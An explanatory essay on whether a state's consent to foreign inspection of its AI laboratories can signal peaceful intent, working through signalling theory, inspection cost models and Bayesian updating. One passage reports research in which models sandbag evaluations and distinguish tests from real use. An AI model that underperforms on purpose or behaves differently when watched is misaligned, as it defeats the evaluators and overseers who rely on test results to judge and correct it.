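# Accepting foreign checks on AI training and testing as a signal of peaceful intent

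## What would a state be agreeing to, and why might agreeing matter more than the result?

Under a foreign check on AI training and testing, one state lets people from another state observe how its laboratories build AI systems and test them for danger. Researchers have proposed such checks mainly to police agreements between rival powers. A government might also accept them to convince a rival that its intentions are peaceful. The procedures the visitors would watch prove rather little about whether the AI is safe, so accepting checks for this purpose looks odd at first.

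Suppose country A runs a leading AI laboratory, and its rival, country B, is uneasy about what goes on there. A admits a team of inspectors from B, who spend some weeks reading the logs of a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. They also watch A's staff test whether the finished model will help a user break into a computer network or grow a pathogen, and they interview engineers about who approved what. They find that A took every step it promised.

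B now knows that A's laboratory does what A said it does. It does not know whether the model is safe, and it still knows little about what A's government wants the model for. But before the team examined any logs, B had already learned that A was willing to let them in. B would also have learned something from a refusal. Acceptance, refusal and the result of the inspection are separate pieces of evidence about A's intentions, and they are easy to confuse.

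### What the inspectors could see

A procedural check means observing whether a laboratory carried out agreed training and testing steps. Company auditing gives a fair idea of what such a check could cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels at which outside auditors could examine the leading AI firms, differing mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

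The checks in the scene with A and B are at about the moderate level. At that level, auditors receive samples of training and testing logs, records of how the firm divided its computing power among projects, part of the training data, and files on past incidents. They interview staff in several departments. They re-run some of the firm's tests to see whether the firm conducted them as it described, and check that the model they examined is the one the firm has released.

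| Level in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues | Access | What auditors can catch | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months with one system and some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months, with log samples, computing records and interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff ignore | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
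| High | Several years, with full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself; collusion among several parties |
| Very high | Continuous, with short-notice visits, tamper-evident logs and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

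Auditors at the moderate level assume that the firm is not actively deceiving them, but B can hardly assume that of a rival government. A host with a second, undeclared project in another building has a fair chance of hiding it. The very high level exists for such cases. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and mention cooperation between the United States and China as a possible use. In January 2026 they judged it infeasible, and guessed that it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

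### Completed steps and safe models

Even a check that nobody can cheat does not establish that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues reserve *verification* for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model, and use *evaluation* for measuring what a model or an organisation is like. A procedural check is verification in this sense. If A claims that its laboratory ran certain tests before release and got certain results, B's inspectors can confirm all of this. But if the tests are poor, the inspectors will still have little idea whether the model is dangerous.

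The tests are poor by the standards of older industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence published before December 2025, with guidance from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that developers cannot give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Makers of other safety-critical technology often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability. Nobody knows how to write such a threshold for a large AI model and then show that the model meets it, partly because researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

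Performance in tests before release also does not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. They describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so an inspector who saw only those tests would have passed both.

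Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. Experimenters have observed models underperforming in evaluations, which is called sandbagging, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. B's inspectors could therefore watch honest staff run a test and still get a misleading result. Attacking the model themselves and finding nothing would not help much either. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. A foreign team visiting for a few weeks faces those limits.

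In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar conclusion about checks between governments. They define verification as any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, and they expect it to rely heavily on inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes. When one country evaluates another's model, they note, the inspectors need to have the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and the test has to be a good one. Better hardware may solve the first two problems, but it will not fix a bad test, so Scher and Thiergart think that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify.

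A laboratory keeps many models at once, including internal research versions with fewer restrictions than the public product. Auditors can also mislead readers by reporting accurately on one model, if readers assume the findings apply to the laboratory's other models.

These limits make a clean result weak evidence of safety, but procedural checks are still useful. Inspectors can catch a laboratory that skips its own tests or reports only the favorable results, and a laboratory that expects a visit will probably be more careful.

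### A safe model and a peaceful government

It is weaker still as evidence of intent. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use, where people use an AI system to cause harm, separately from malfunctions, where the system fails or slips out of control. Most laboratory safety work on malfunctions tries to make a model do what its operators want, which doesn't show whether they want something terrible.

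A well-meaning government can build a dangerous system, because even the best available procedures can miss something, and the model may then do damage that nobody in the country wanted. A hostile government can also follow every safety procedure sincerely. If state A plans to use AI to shut down state B's power grid, A would want a model that is reliable, cannot be stolen and never acts without orders, so it would run the tests whether or not B was observing.

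A bad result is ambiguous too. If the inspectors discover that A's staff skipped a test, the most likely explanation is haste, and a peaceful government under competitive pressure can be as hasty as any other. Discovering an undeclared computing centre running an undeclared project would be less ambiguous, but procedural checks aren't designed to find one.

B cares about A's intentions because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. When a state strengthens itself for protection, its neighbours can see the new strength but not the motive. They feel less safe and strengthen themselves too, which makes the first state feel less safe. In this way, two governments that would both prefer to leave each other alone can end up in an arms race or a war.

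*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes an AI version with the United States as the leading power. Its rivals might come to fear that powerful AI would let Washington threaten their survival, and might consider attacking first. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can provide so large an advantage, but the rivals' belief that it can may be enough to create a risk of war. That private companies do most of the work does little to reassure rivals. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go. The researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Inspecting a private laboratory can therefore matter to relations between governments.

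In the theory that Patell and Guest draw on, each state has a *type*, meaning characteristics that its rivals cannot observe. The relevant one here is what the state wants and would do if it could. A cooperative state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival, while a hostile state would exploit the rival given the chance. *Reassurance* means persuading a rival that one's aims are compatible with its security. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who is unsure about a state's capabilities and intentions may need only somewhat more confidence to stay below the point at which it would start a war. Accepting inspectors would only have to provide that added confidence, which is much less than certainty.

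### Why consent can carry information

A state can tell a rival that it means no harm, but a hostile state would say the same. Such a statement is *cheap talk*, meaning a statement or gesture that a peaceful or a hostile state could make without giving anything up. By itself, it gives the rival little or no reason to believe the state making it. A public promise is not always cheap talk, since a government that breaks it may lose face at home and abroad. But a hostile state that expects to be overwhelmingly strong by then may not mind.

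A *signal* is an action from which others can infer something they cannot see for themselves. The standard example comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 paper "Job Market Signaling", in which employers cannot tell in advance which applicants will be productive. Applicants know more about their own productivity, and the able ones can show it by getting formal education. Spence shared the 2001 Nobel Prize for work on markets where one side knows more than the other, according to Econlib's *Michael Spence*.

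The model in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* has two groups of workers. Employers see a worker's years of education but not their productivity. Getting *e* years of education costs one group *c₁e* and the other *c₂e*, where *c₂* is smaller than *c₁*. These costs include effort and misery as well as fees.

Suppose employers pay graduates 10 more than other workers, and a degree costs an able applicant 6 and a less able one 14. Able applicants enrol and gain 4. Less able applicants would lose 4, so they don't enrol, and an employer can sort everyone correctly by looking only at the diploma. If the degree cost both groups 6, everyone would enrol and the diploma would carry no information. Raising the cost to 14 for both groups wouldn't help the employer either, because nobody would enrol. The signal works only if its cost differs between the groups. LSE's course notes *Signaling and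 Screening* (2009) give the condition as a negative correlation between the signal's cost and productivity.

The degree in the example would sort applicants just as well if it taught students nothing that employers could use. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the case to show that people in a free market may spend on socially unproductive signals.

Likewise, B can learn something from A's consent even if the inspection neither makes A's model safer nor proves it safe, as long as a hostile A would have been more reluctant to agree. A hostile A might be more reluctant for at least one reason, which is that it may have a hidden project to protect. Inspectors who came to read training logs may stumble on the project, or an engineer may mention it in an interview. A cooperative A has no such project to lose. Brundage and colleagues guess that an audit at the moderate level might cost $1,000,000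 or more, but any state with a leading AI laboratory can pay that whatever its plans are, so B learns little from A's willingness to pay.

Definitions of a *costly signal* vary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals in a 2023 brief as statements or actions for which the sender is penalised if it backs down, and includes public commitments to test AI models. This definition works well for promises. For inspections, a more useful definition is a signal that one type of state is more willing to send than the other because the net cost differs between them, since a signal that both types would readily send does not help distinguish them.

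The comparison with job applicants is imperfect. An employer who hires the wrong person finds out within months and can dismiss him, but B might find out about A too late to do anything. An applicant's ability also stays roughly the same, whereas a state's type can change with its leaders or, as Patell and Guest stress, as its own power grows.

B has to keep the three pieces of evidence separate. A's consent is a choice, and B learns about A's type from A's choices. The clean result that follows is mostly evidence about A's laboratory. If a hostile A would have produced the same result, B should not add that result to the reassurance it took from A's consent.

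Refusing checks is also a choice, but B cannot simply treat it as a sign of hostile intent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. For a state, that inference depends almost entirely on whether the refusal is justified. A government with legitimate military secrets near its AI laboratories has a good reason to keep inspectors out, but it cannot easily prove this without revealing the secrets.

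### Brundage on "benignness"

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and the lead author of the auditing paper, looked for a word that covers both the safety of the model and the intentions behind it. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the American election of 2024, settles on "benignness". An AI system or organisation is benign if it is "not a significant danger to third parties", and to signal this credibly is to give outsiders high confidence in the following:

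- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so badly that thieves could.
- What it says about evaluating and reducing risks is complete and accurate.
- What it says about how people use its technology, and about the restrictions on that use, is complete and accurate.
- It is not currently planning to harm others on purpose, and if that changed there would be visible signs early enough to act on.

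He found the term "safety" too narrow, because people in AI often use it to mean only avoiding accidents, and he wanted to include malicious use. A procedural check provides direct evidence about the developer's statements on evaluation, some evidence about the danger of accidents, and very little about the plans. Anything B learns about the plans from the arrangement will mostly have to come from A's willingness to enter it.

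Brundage calls the problem urgent because he expects that, without a solution, companies and militaries that cannot tell whether their rivals are being careful will cut corners for fear that someone less scrupulous will overtake them. Good signals would make it easier for them to be cautious, because they would know that others were being careful too. This is an argument about incentives, and he does not measure the effect. It is consistent with the report by Bengio and colleagues that countries may be less inclined to accept safety measures that slow them down if they think others are not taking comparable ones. AI capabilities are also improving quickly, while methods for showing benignness still need research and trial runs.

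He does not think it will be easy. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can serve harmless or harmful ends, and disclosing the information that would show which is intended may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Some governments may also prefer to look dangerous, to deter others. He can imagine militaries one day testing each other's AI systems to clarify the intent behind particular projects, which could avoid a war neither side wants, but only on much stronger foundations than existed when he wrote. He also thinks large stocks of computing power need to be tracked, because otherwise a rival government will remain under suspicion even after showing that some of its projects are benign.

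## When does accepting checks distinguish a cooperative state from a hostile one?

Whether A's consent is evidence of its intentions depends on what A loses by admitting inspectors, and on whether a hostile A would lose more. International relations scholars have classified such costs and developed a well-known model of how two wary states can use them to build trust. Neither the classification nor the model fits AI inspections exactly, but both help determine when consent should count as evidence.

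### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a message to another state believable. Leaders *tie their hands* when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, usually because an audience at home heard the promise and will punish them. They *sink costs* when they spend heavily at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover the money whether or not they keep their word.

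These two costs differ in when the state incurs them and in whether it can avoid them by keeping its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) pointed out that these differences allow four combinations, of which earlier work had named only two. It added *installment costs*, which the state will incur in the future whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which it incurs at once but can offset by keeping its word.

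| Kind of cost | When A pays | Does it matter whether A keeps its word? | Example from an AI inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, A pays only if it breaks its word | A's president publicly promises that B's inspectors may return every year, and would lose face by barring them |
| Sunk | At once | No | A builds secure rooms in which the inspectors can read training logs |
| Installment | Later | No | A's engineers will spend several weeks a year answering the inspectors' questions and re-running tests |
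| Reducible | At once | Yes, A recovers some of the expense if it keeps its word | A rebuilds its logging software to make later inspections cheaper, which pays off only if the inspections continue |

Quek's example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the United States must also guard and staff it as long as it stands. For reducible costs, Quek mentions someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing took some effort, but a person who really leaves would have to pack anyway, so the threat is easier to believe.

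Most of this theory concerns threats. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the cost if it fights, because fewer of its people die in the war, so its threat to fight becomes more credible. A state that wants to reassure a rival instead needs costs that it can recover by staying peaceful. Patell and Guest adapt reducible costs to this purpose by having the state hand assets to a third party, which would return them only if the state kept its promise.

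A real inspection agreement would probably involve all four kinds. CSET lists AI test facilities under sunk costs, and sustained verification and the tracking of chips in data centres under installment costs. An agreement between A and B could easily include all three. Mixing the kinds can change how a signal works. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) observes that mobilising troops costs money regardless of the outcome and also ties a government's hands, because it improves the odds of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model because of this mixture, but was impossible in models with only one kind of cost.

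A state can stop incurring installment costs, which weakens inspections as a signal. A could admit inspectors for two years and then end the visits, citing security. Quek thinks such a signal may need support from tied hands, meaning a commitment that would hurt the state to break. A public promise from A would help, but B should still give less weight to promised visits than to visits that have taken place.

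B cannot infer A's type just from the kind of cost A bears. Secure reading rooms cost a hostile A as much as a cooperative one. Tied hands can make B safer without revealing anything about A. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a state promises not to use AI to overwhelm its rival and incurs a penalty if it breaks the promise. If the penalty is larger than the gain a hostile state expects from overwhelming the rival, both types make the promise and keep it. The rival still cannot tell which type it faces, but it has no reason to attack. If the penalty is smaller, a hostile state would make the promise, wait until it was strong and then break it, so a promise from either type gives the rival little assurance.

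A commitment changes what a state will do, whereas a signal reveals what it already wanted. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars often confused the two before Fearon distinguished them. Procedural checks are unlikely to work as a commitment, because a penalty that would restrain a hostile great power is hard to find, and the embarrassment of barring some inspectors is surely too small. If accepting checks is going to reassure B, it will have to work as a signal.

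### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asked how states that distrust each other could start to cooperate. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He returned to the model in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) present the model with simple payoffs, so readers can follow the argument with numbers.

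Two states each choose whether to cooperate or to compete. Each knows its own type but not the other's. What a state gets depends on its type and on both choices:

| | The other state cooperates | The other state competes |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperative state cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| A cooperative state competes | 1 | 0 |
| A hostile state cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| A hostile state competes | 2 | 0 |

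Both types of state lose 1 if they cooperate and the other side takes advantage. They differ only in what they prefer when the other side cooperates: a cooperative state would rather cooperate too, while a hostile state would rather take advantage. A hostile state therefore does better by competing, whatever the other side does.

A cooperative state's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other state is to be cooperative. Kydd calls this probability *trust*, written here as *t*. If another cooperative state would cooperate, then cooperating brings 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, an average of 3*t* − 1. Competing brings 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, an average of *t*. Cooperating is therefore better only if *t* is above 0.5, which is the trust threshold for these payoffs.

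Now suppose that each state gives the other only a 20% chance of being cooperative. If they play once, they will compete, even if both are cooperative and would have preferred to get along. Kydd's solution is to let them play a trial round first. The trial's payoffs are those of the main round multiplied by a weight *α*, so a low *α* means little is at stake.

Suppose each state treats cooperation in the trial as proof that the other is a cooperative type, and competition as proof that it is a hostile one. These beliefs are reasonable only if, given these beliefs, cooperative types choose to cooperate in the trial and hostile types choose to compete. Whether they do depends on *α*.

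A cooperative state that cooperates in the trial gets 2*α* there and 2 in the main round if its opponent is also cooperative. If its opponent is hostile, it loses *α* and then protects itself. A cooperative state that competes in the trial gets *α* against a cooperative opponent, which will not trust it afterwards, and nothing against a hostile one.

A hostile state that competes in the trial gets 2*α* from a cooperative opponent, who then stops cooperating. It can also copy the cooperative type. That brings *α* in the trial and then 2 in the main round, when it betrays an opponent who has come to trust it, but it loses *α* if the opponent was hostile too. With *t* at 0.2, the average payoffs over both rounds are as follows:

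| Weight of the trial, *α* | Cooperative state if it cooperates / competes | Hostile state if it cooperates / competes | Who cooperates in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 | Both types |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only the cooperative type |
| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 | Neither type |

When *α* is 0.3, the trial puts so little at risk that a hostile state will cooperate in it to set up the later betrayal, so cooperation doesn't distinguish it from a cooperative state. When *α* is 0.8, the risk is too great for even a cooperative state to accept. When *α* is 0.5, a cooperative state cooperates in the trial and a hostile one does not, so each reveals its type. Two cooperative states can then cooperate in the main round, although each began with far less trust in the other than that would have required.

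Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, call this a Goldilocks problem because they think a gesture will nearly always be either too risky for a cooperative state to make or too small to deter a hostile one from making it. Kydd replies that some intermediate gesture always exists. Both types of state lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but only a hostile state also gives up a chance to exploit the other side. A cooperative state is therefore always somewhat more willing to take the risk, and Kydd concludes that reassurance is possible "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with."

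This is right within the model, but the range of suitable gestures can be very narrow. With the payoffs above and trust (*t*) below 0.5, the types separate when the gesture's weight, *α*, lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). That range is 0.40 to about 0.67 at a trust of 0.2, but only 0.10 to about 0.11 at a trust of 0.05. Governments that distrust each other this much would have to choose the size of their gesture more precisely than diplomacy allows. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, middling stakes worked best, as Kydd predicts, but players cooperated less than the model implies, and low initial trust made cooperation harder.

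A gesture below the range can still help distinguish cooperative states from hostile ones when trust and stakes are both low. In the model, hostile states then copy the gesture only some of the time, so a state that makes it is a little more likely to be cooperative than one that doesn't.

In Kydd's model, cooperating in the trial round is worse for a hostile state than for a cooperative one because the hostile state gives up an immediate chance to exploit its rival. A hostile A that lets B's inspectors read its training logs gives up no such chance, since it can continue its preparations in another building. Accepting inspectors therefore distinguishes a cooperative A from a hostile one only if something else about the visit is worse for the hostile one.

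### A model of accepting inspectors

Accepting checks may be more dangerous for a hostile state, most obviously because inspectors could find a building it is hiding. A simple model shows how large this danger must be for acceptance to distinguish a hostile state from a cooperative one. The numbers in the model are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that A gains *G* if B believes it is cooperative. B might then give up plans for a preventive attack or feel less need to race. Whether it is cooperative or hostile, A also loses *L* by accepting the checks, because of *leakage*, which means secrets that the inspectors learn beyond what the check was for.

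A hostile A also has a hidden project. With probability *q*, inspectors who came for the procedural check come across evidence of it (*incidental detection*). A then loses *K*, which covers B's response and the loss of the trust A had just gained.

The cooperative state accepts the inspectors if

*G* > *L*

and the hostile state accepts them if its own gain is large enough to cover the extra risk:

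*G* > *L* + *qK*

Suppose *G* is 10 for a cooperative state and 16 for a hostile one, which may gain more from B's trust because it could finish its preparations undisturbed. Let *L* be 6 and *K* be 40. The cooperative state accepts because it gains 10 − 6 = 4. The hostile state gains 16 − 6 = 10 after leakage but has an expected loss of 40*q* from detection, so it accepts if *q* is below 0.25.

Suppose that the inspectors stay in one building and have only a 5% chance of noticing anything. The hostile state expects to lose 2 from detection and gain 8 overall, so it has even more reason to accept the visit than the cooperative state does. Both types accept, or *pool* in signalling terms, and B learns nothing from A's acceptance. If B put the probability that A was cooperative at 0.5 beforehand, it should still put it at 0.5 afterwards.

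If the chance of detection rises to 30%, the hostile state expects to lose 12 and would end up 2 worse off by accepting, so it refuses. The cooperative state's expected payoff stays the same because it has no hidden project to lose. Only a cooperative A accepts, so B can conclude from acceptance alone that A is cooperative.

B would never be certain in practice, because it does not know A's payoffs and A may misjudge them too. In the example, the inspectors read the same logs and watch the same tests in both cases. B's conclusion changes only because a hostile A has more to fear from having them there.

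The threshold for *q* depends heavily on *K*. If the hostile state would lose 100 from being discovered, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make it hesitate. If it would lose only 20, the chance must be 50%. A hostile state that expects to be too strong to punish by the time anyone finds out has a small *K*, so B will struggle to deter it with any inspection that a cooperative state would accept.

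B needs no chance of detection if only the cooperative state gains more from being believed than it loses through leakage. Suppose the hostile state gains only 8 from being believed, perhaps because the main reward is a long partnership that it does not want, and each state would lose 9 through leakage. The cooperative state gains 10, so it accepts and comes out 1 ahead, while the hostile state refuses because it would lose 1. Both types would lose the same amount through leakage, so they separate because the cooperative state values B's trust more. Job applicants who found a diploma equally hard to earn but received different rewards from it would separate in the same way.

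Making an inspection more painful can make accepting it a worse signal. Suppose the hostile state again gains 16 and faces a 5% chance of detection, but the leakage rises from 6 to 12. The cooperative state would now lose 2 by accepting, so it refuses, while the hostile state would still come out 2 ahead, so it accepts. If B understands the situation, it should treat consent as a sign of hostility.

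| Gain, cooperative / hostile | *L* | *q* | Net result, cooperative / hostile | Who accepts | B's belief that A is cooperative if A accepts, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 16 | 6 | 0.05 | 4 / 8 | Both | 0.5 |
| 10 / 16 | 6 | 0.30 | 4 / −2 | Cooperative only | 1 |
| 10 / 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 / −1 | Cooperative only | 1 |
| 10 / 16 | 12 | 0.05 | −2 / 2 | Hostile only | 0 |

Patell and Guest similarly prove that no sunk cost can distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. In their model, a rival will start a preventive war unless it believes that the leading state is restrained. A restrained state will accept a sunk cost up to the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive state will accept that much plus whatever it expects to gain by overwhelming the rival later. If the war would cost 10 and the later conquest would bring 6, the restrained state will accept at most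 10 and the aggressive one at most 16. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Patell and Guest find the same for installment costs.

This is a serious objection to treating the burden of inspections as a signal, but it does not rule out inspections themselves, because the proof assumes that they burden both types equally. Incidental detection breaks that assumption, since only a state with a hidden project risks having it discovered. Accepting that risk resembles a tied-hands signal, if B reads A's consent as an implied promise that A has nothing to hide. But a state whose hands are tied can decide later whether to break its word, whereas a hostile A with a project under way has broken it before the inspectors arrive. It can still close or move the project first, and it will do so if that is less damaging than the risk of discovery.

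The model also takes *G* as given, although B will reward consent only if it ends up trusting A enough. This simplification affects what B can conclude. Suppose B needs a belief of 0.7 before it calls off its own preparations. If both types accept and the belief stays at 0.5, A has leaked its secrets and gained nothing, so neither type had a reason to accept. Pooling makes sense when B already trusts A just about enough and would stop trusting it if A refused. A then accepts to avoid looking suspicious, and *G* is what it would lose by refusing.

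Another simplification is that a cooperative state has nothing for the inspectors to find. If it runs a defensive military project that B would mistake for a hostile one, it also faces an expected loss like *qK*. With the numbers above, a 10% chance of losing 40 would cancel the cooperative state's gain of 4. Consent is informative only to the extent that a visit is riskier for a hostile A than for a cooperative one.

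Wider access raises both *q* and *L*, because inspectors who visit more places and talk to more people are more likely to find a hidden project but also learn more of the host's secrets. Suppose it raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.30 and *L* from 6 to 9. The cooperative state still accepts, though it gains only 1, while the hostile state would lose 5 by accepting. But if the same access raises *L* to 11, both types refuse and B can't tell them apart. The best access to request is the kind that most increases the chance of finding a hidden project for each secret an honest host has to reveal.

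The visit to A's laboratory probably would not reach the threshold. An audit at the moderate level can miss undeclared training runs, which suggests a *q* closer to 0.05 than to 0.30. The true figure would depend on how well A had hidden its project, how many of its staff knew about it, and whether any of them were inclined to talk.

### Consent and a clean result as separate evidence

Real states will behave less neatly than the two in the model. Cooperative governments sometimes refuse inspectors because a minister objects or a laboratory has a trade secret to protect, and hostile ones differ in how well they have hidden their activities. B will therefore have to consider how often each type of state accepts checks, and it can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

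To illustrate the rule, suppose there are 100 states, 50 cooperative and 50 hostile, so B's starting belief that any one of them is cooperative is 0.5. If cooperative states accept checks 90% of the time and hostile ones 60%, then 45 cooperative states and 30 hostile ones accept. Once a state accepts, B's belief that it is cooperative should therefore rise to 45/75, or 0.6.

That is a modest gain, given how different the two rates are. A refusal would change B's belief more, because most states of both types accept. Only 5 cooperative states refuse, against 20 hostile ones, so B's belief after a refusal should fall to 5/25, or 0.2. The size of the drop depends on how often cooperative states refuse for reasons of their own. If they accepted only 70% of the time, with hostile states still at 60%, a refusal would lower B's belief only to about 0.43.

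How much a clean result should raise B's belief that a state is cooperative depends on how often inspectors would find nothing at a hostile one. Suppose that both types always accept and that *q* is 0.2, which is low enough for the hostile state in the model to accept. Acceptance then leaves B's belief at 0.5. Inspectors find nothing at the 50 cooperative states. At the 50 hostile ones, they find the hidden project in 10 cases and miss it in 40. So 90 inspections find nothing, 50 of them in cooperative states, and B's belief should rise to 50/90, or about 0.56.

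B becomes slightly more confident in A's intentions because the inspectors could have come across something worse and did not. Whether A's model passed its tests plays no part in this small rise. If the inspectors had no chance of coming across something worse, a clean result would not change B's opinion of A's intentions.

B can combine the evidence from A's consent and from a clean visit, as long as it counts each only once. In the population where 45 cooperative and 30 hostile states accept, inspectors with a *q* of 0.2 expose 6 of the hostile ones. Of the 69 clean visits, 45 are in cooperative states, so B's belief that A is cooperative is about 0.65. A's consent raises that belief from 0.5 to 0.6, and the clean visit raises it from 0.6 to 0.65.

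Even this may overstate what B learns from a clean visit, because the hostile states that accept checks are likely to be the ones that have hidden their projects well, while those with careless cover stories refuse. If the chance of detection is 0.2 for hostile states in general but only 0.05 for those that let inspectors in, a clean visit raises B's belief that the state is cooperative from 0.6 to about 0.61. The better hostile states are at judging their own chances of exposure, the less weight B should give a clean visit.

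In the case where *q* was 0.30 and the types separated completely, every hostile state refused, so the inspectors visited only cooperative states and never found a hidden project. B still needed inspectors who were able to find one. If it replaced them with people who could not, hostile states would notice and begin to accept, and consent would no longer distinguish the two types.

For the same reason, B should not judge a check's value as a signal of intent by how much it proves about the model. Suppose A sends B its test results over a secure link, along with a mathematical proof that the model will never malfunction. Such a proof is far beyond what anyone can produce today. Leakage is 1 and the chance of detecting another project is zero. The cooperative state gains 9 and the hostile state gains 15, so both would accept. B therefore learns that the model is safe but nothing about what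 A wants.

In the other arrangement, B's inspectors come in person to watch a test that everyone knows is poor. To reach it, they have to walk through the computing centre, see how much power it draws and talk to engineers who have worked on other things. The test result makes almost no difference to anyone. But if the visit gives the inspectors a 30% chance of noticing a hidden project, and leakage stays at 6, the hostile state will keep them out and the cooperative state will let them in. B can then infer from A's consent that A is peaceful, even though the procedure proves nothing about safety. This inference holds only if a hostile A would have needed a project that the visit could expose. A hostile government that plans to misuse the model it has declared has no such project for inspectors to find, so it could also accept the visit.

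## Why might a hostile state accept the checks too?

A hostile government that has nothing to hide in its laboratories may want inspectors there even more than a peaceful government does. If A is preparing to dominate B, it needs time above all, and B's trust would provide it. On this view, A's consent reveals nothing about its intentions, and if B relaxes because of it, B may not get a chance to correct the mistake. The argument is strongest for a state that expects AI to make it overwhelmingly powerful.

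### The value of being left alone

Patell and Guest call such power a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get one's way in every area of international politics and to keep that position indefinitely. They prove that sunk and installment costs cannot separate the two types. A restrained A sends the signal only to avoid a preventive war, while an aggressive A also wants the conquest that this advantage would later allow, so it will accept any such cost that a restrained A would.

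Patell and Guest try to make the signal work by changing what the aggressive state wants. Suppose it fears losing an unused advantage once B builds powerful AI too, and would rather fight B now than hold back later. Tied hands can then distinguish it from a peaceful state. If the war costs 10 and the conquest is worth 6, it would refuse a commitment with a penalty of 16 or more for breaking its word, because conquest would then leave it no better off than fighting at once, and keeping its word would leave it worse off. But sunk costs fail even against this unusual state, for the same reason as before.

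Inspections have an advantage over sunk costs, because only a hostile A has a hidden project to lose. How much this deters A from accepting inspections depends on how B responds to a refusal. In Patell and Guest's model, B attacks if it does not get the signal it wants. If B did the same over inspections, a hostile A would face war whether it refused the inspectors or admitted them and they found the project, so it would have little to lose by admitting them.

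Suppose avoiding the war is worth 10 to A, the later conquest is worth 100, and losing secrets to the inspectors would hurt A by 6. By accepting, A risks 6 for a chance of gaining 110, so it will accept unless the inspectors are about 95% certain to find the project. In the simple model of inspections, a 25% chance of discovery was enough to deter A from accepting, but only because discovery hurt A much more than refusal did. B can therefore learn less from A's acceptance when it punishes refusal more harshly.

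### Good behaviour under constraint

Patell and Guest describe a *power shift* problem. B can observe how A acts today, when other states can still hurt A, but B needs to know how A will act when they can't. The penalties for breaking a promise may also shrink. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Governments usually hold each other to their word because they expect to deal with each other again, and a state with a decisive advantage may not care how others deal with it. Its voters may not mind a broken promise to an enemy, particularly if they benefit. Patell and Guest doubt that A would have nothing to lose by breaking its promise, since a government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but they don't think this preference is enough to make a promise credible.

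If A gains its advantage after five years of clean inspections, it can expel the inspectors the following week. All five years of evidence would come from a period when A had good reasons to behave.

Rising powers posed the same problem long before AI. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state that challenges a stronger one too early invites containment. A hostile rising state does better to cooperate while it grows and pursue its aims later, under better conditions. Since peaceful rising states cooperate too, the stronger state can't tell which kind it is facing.

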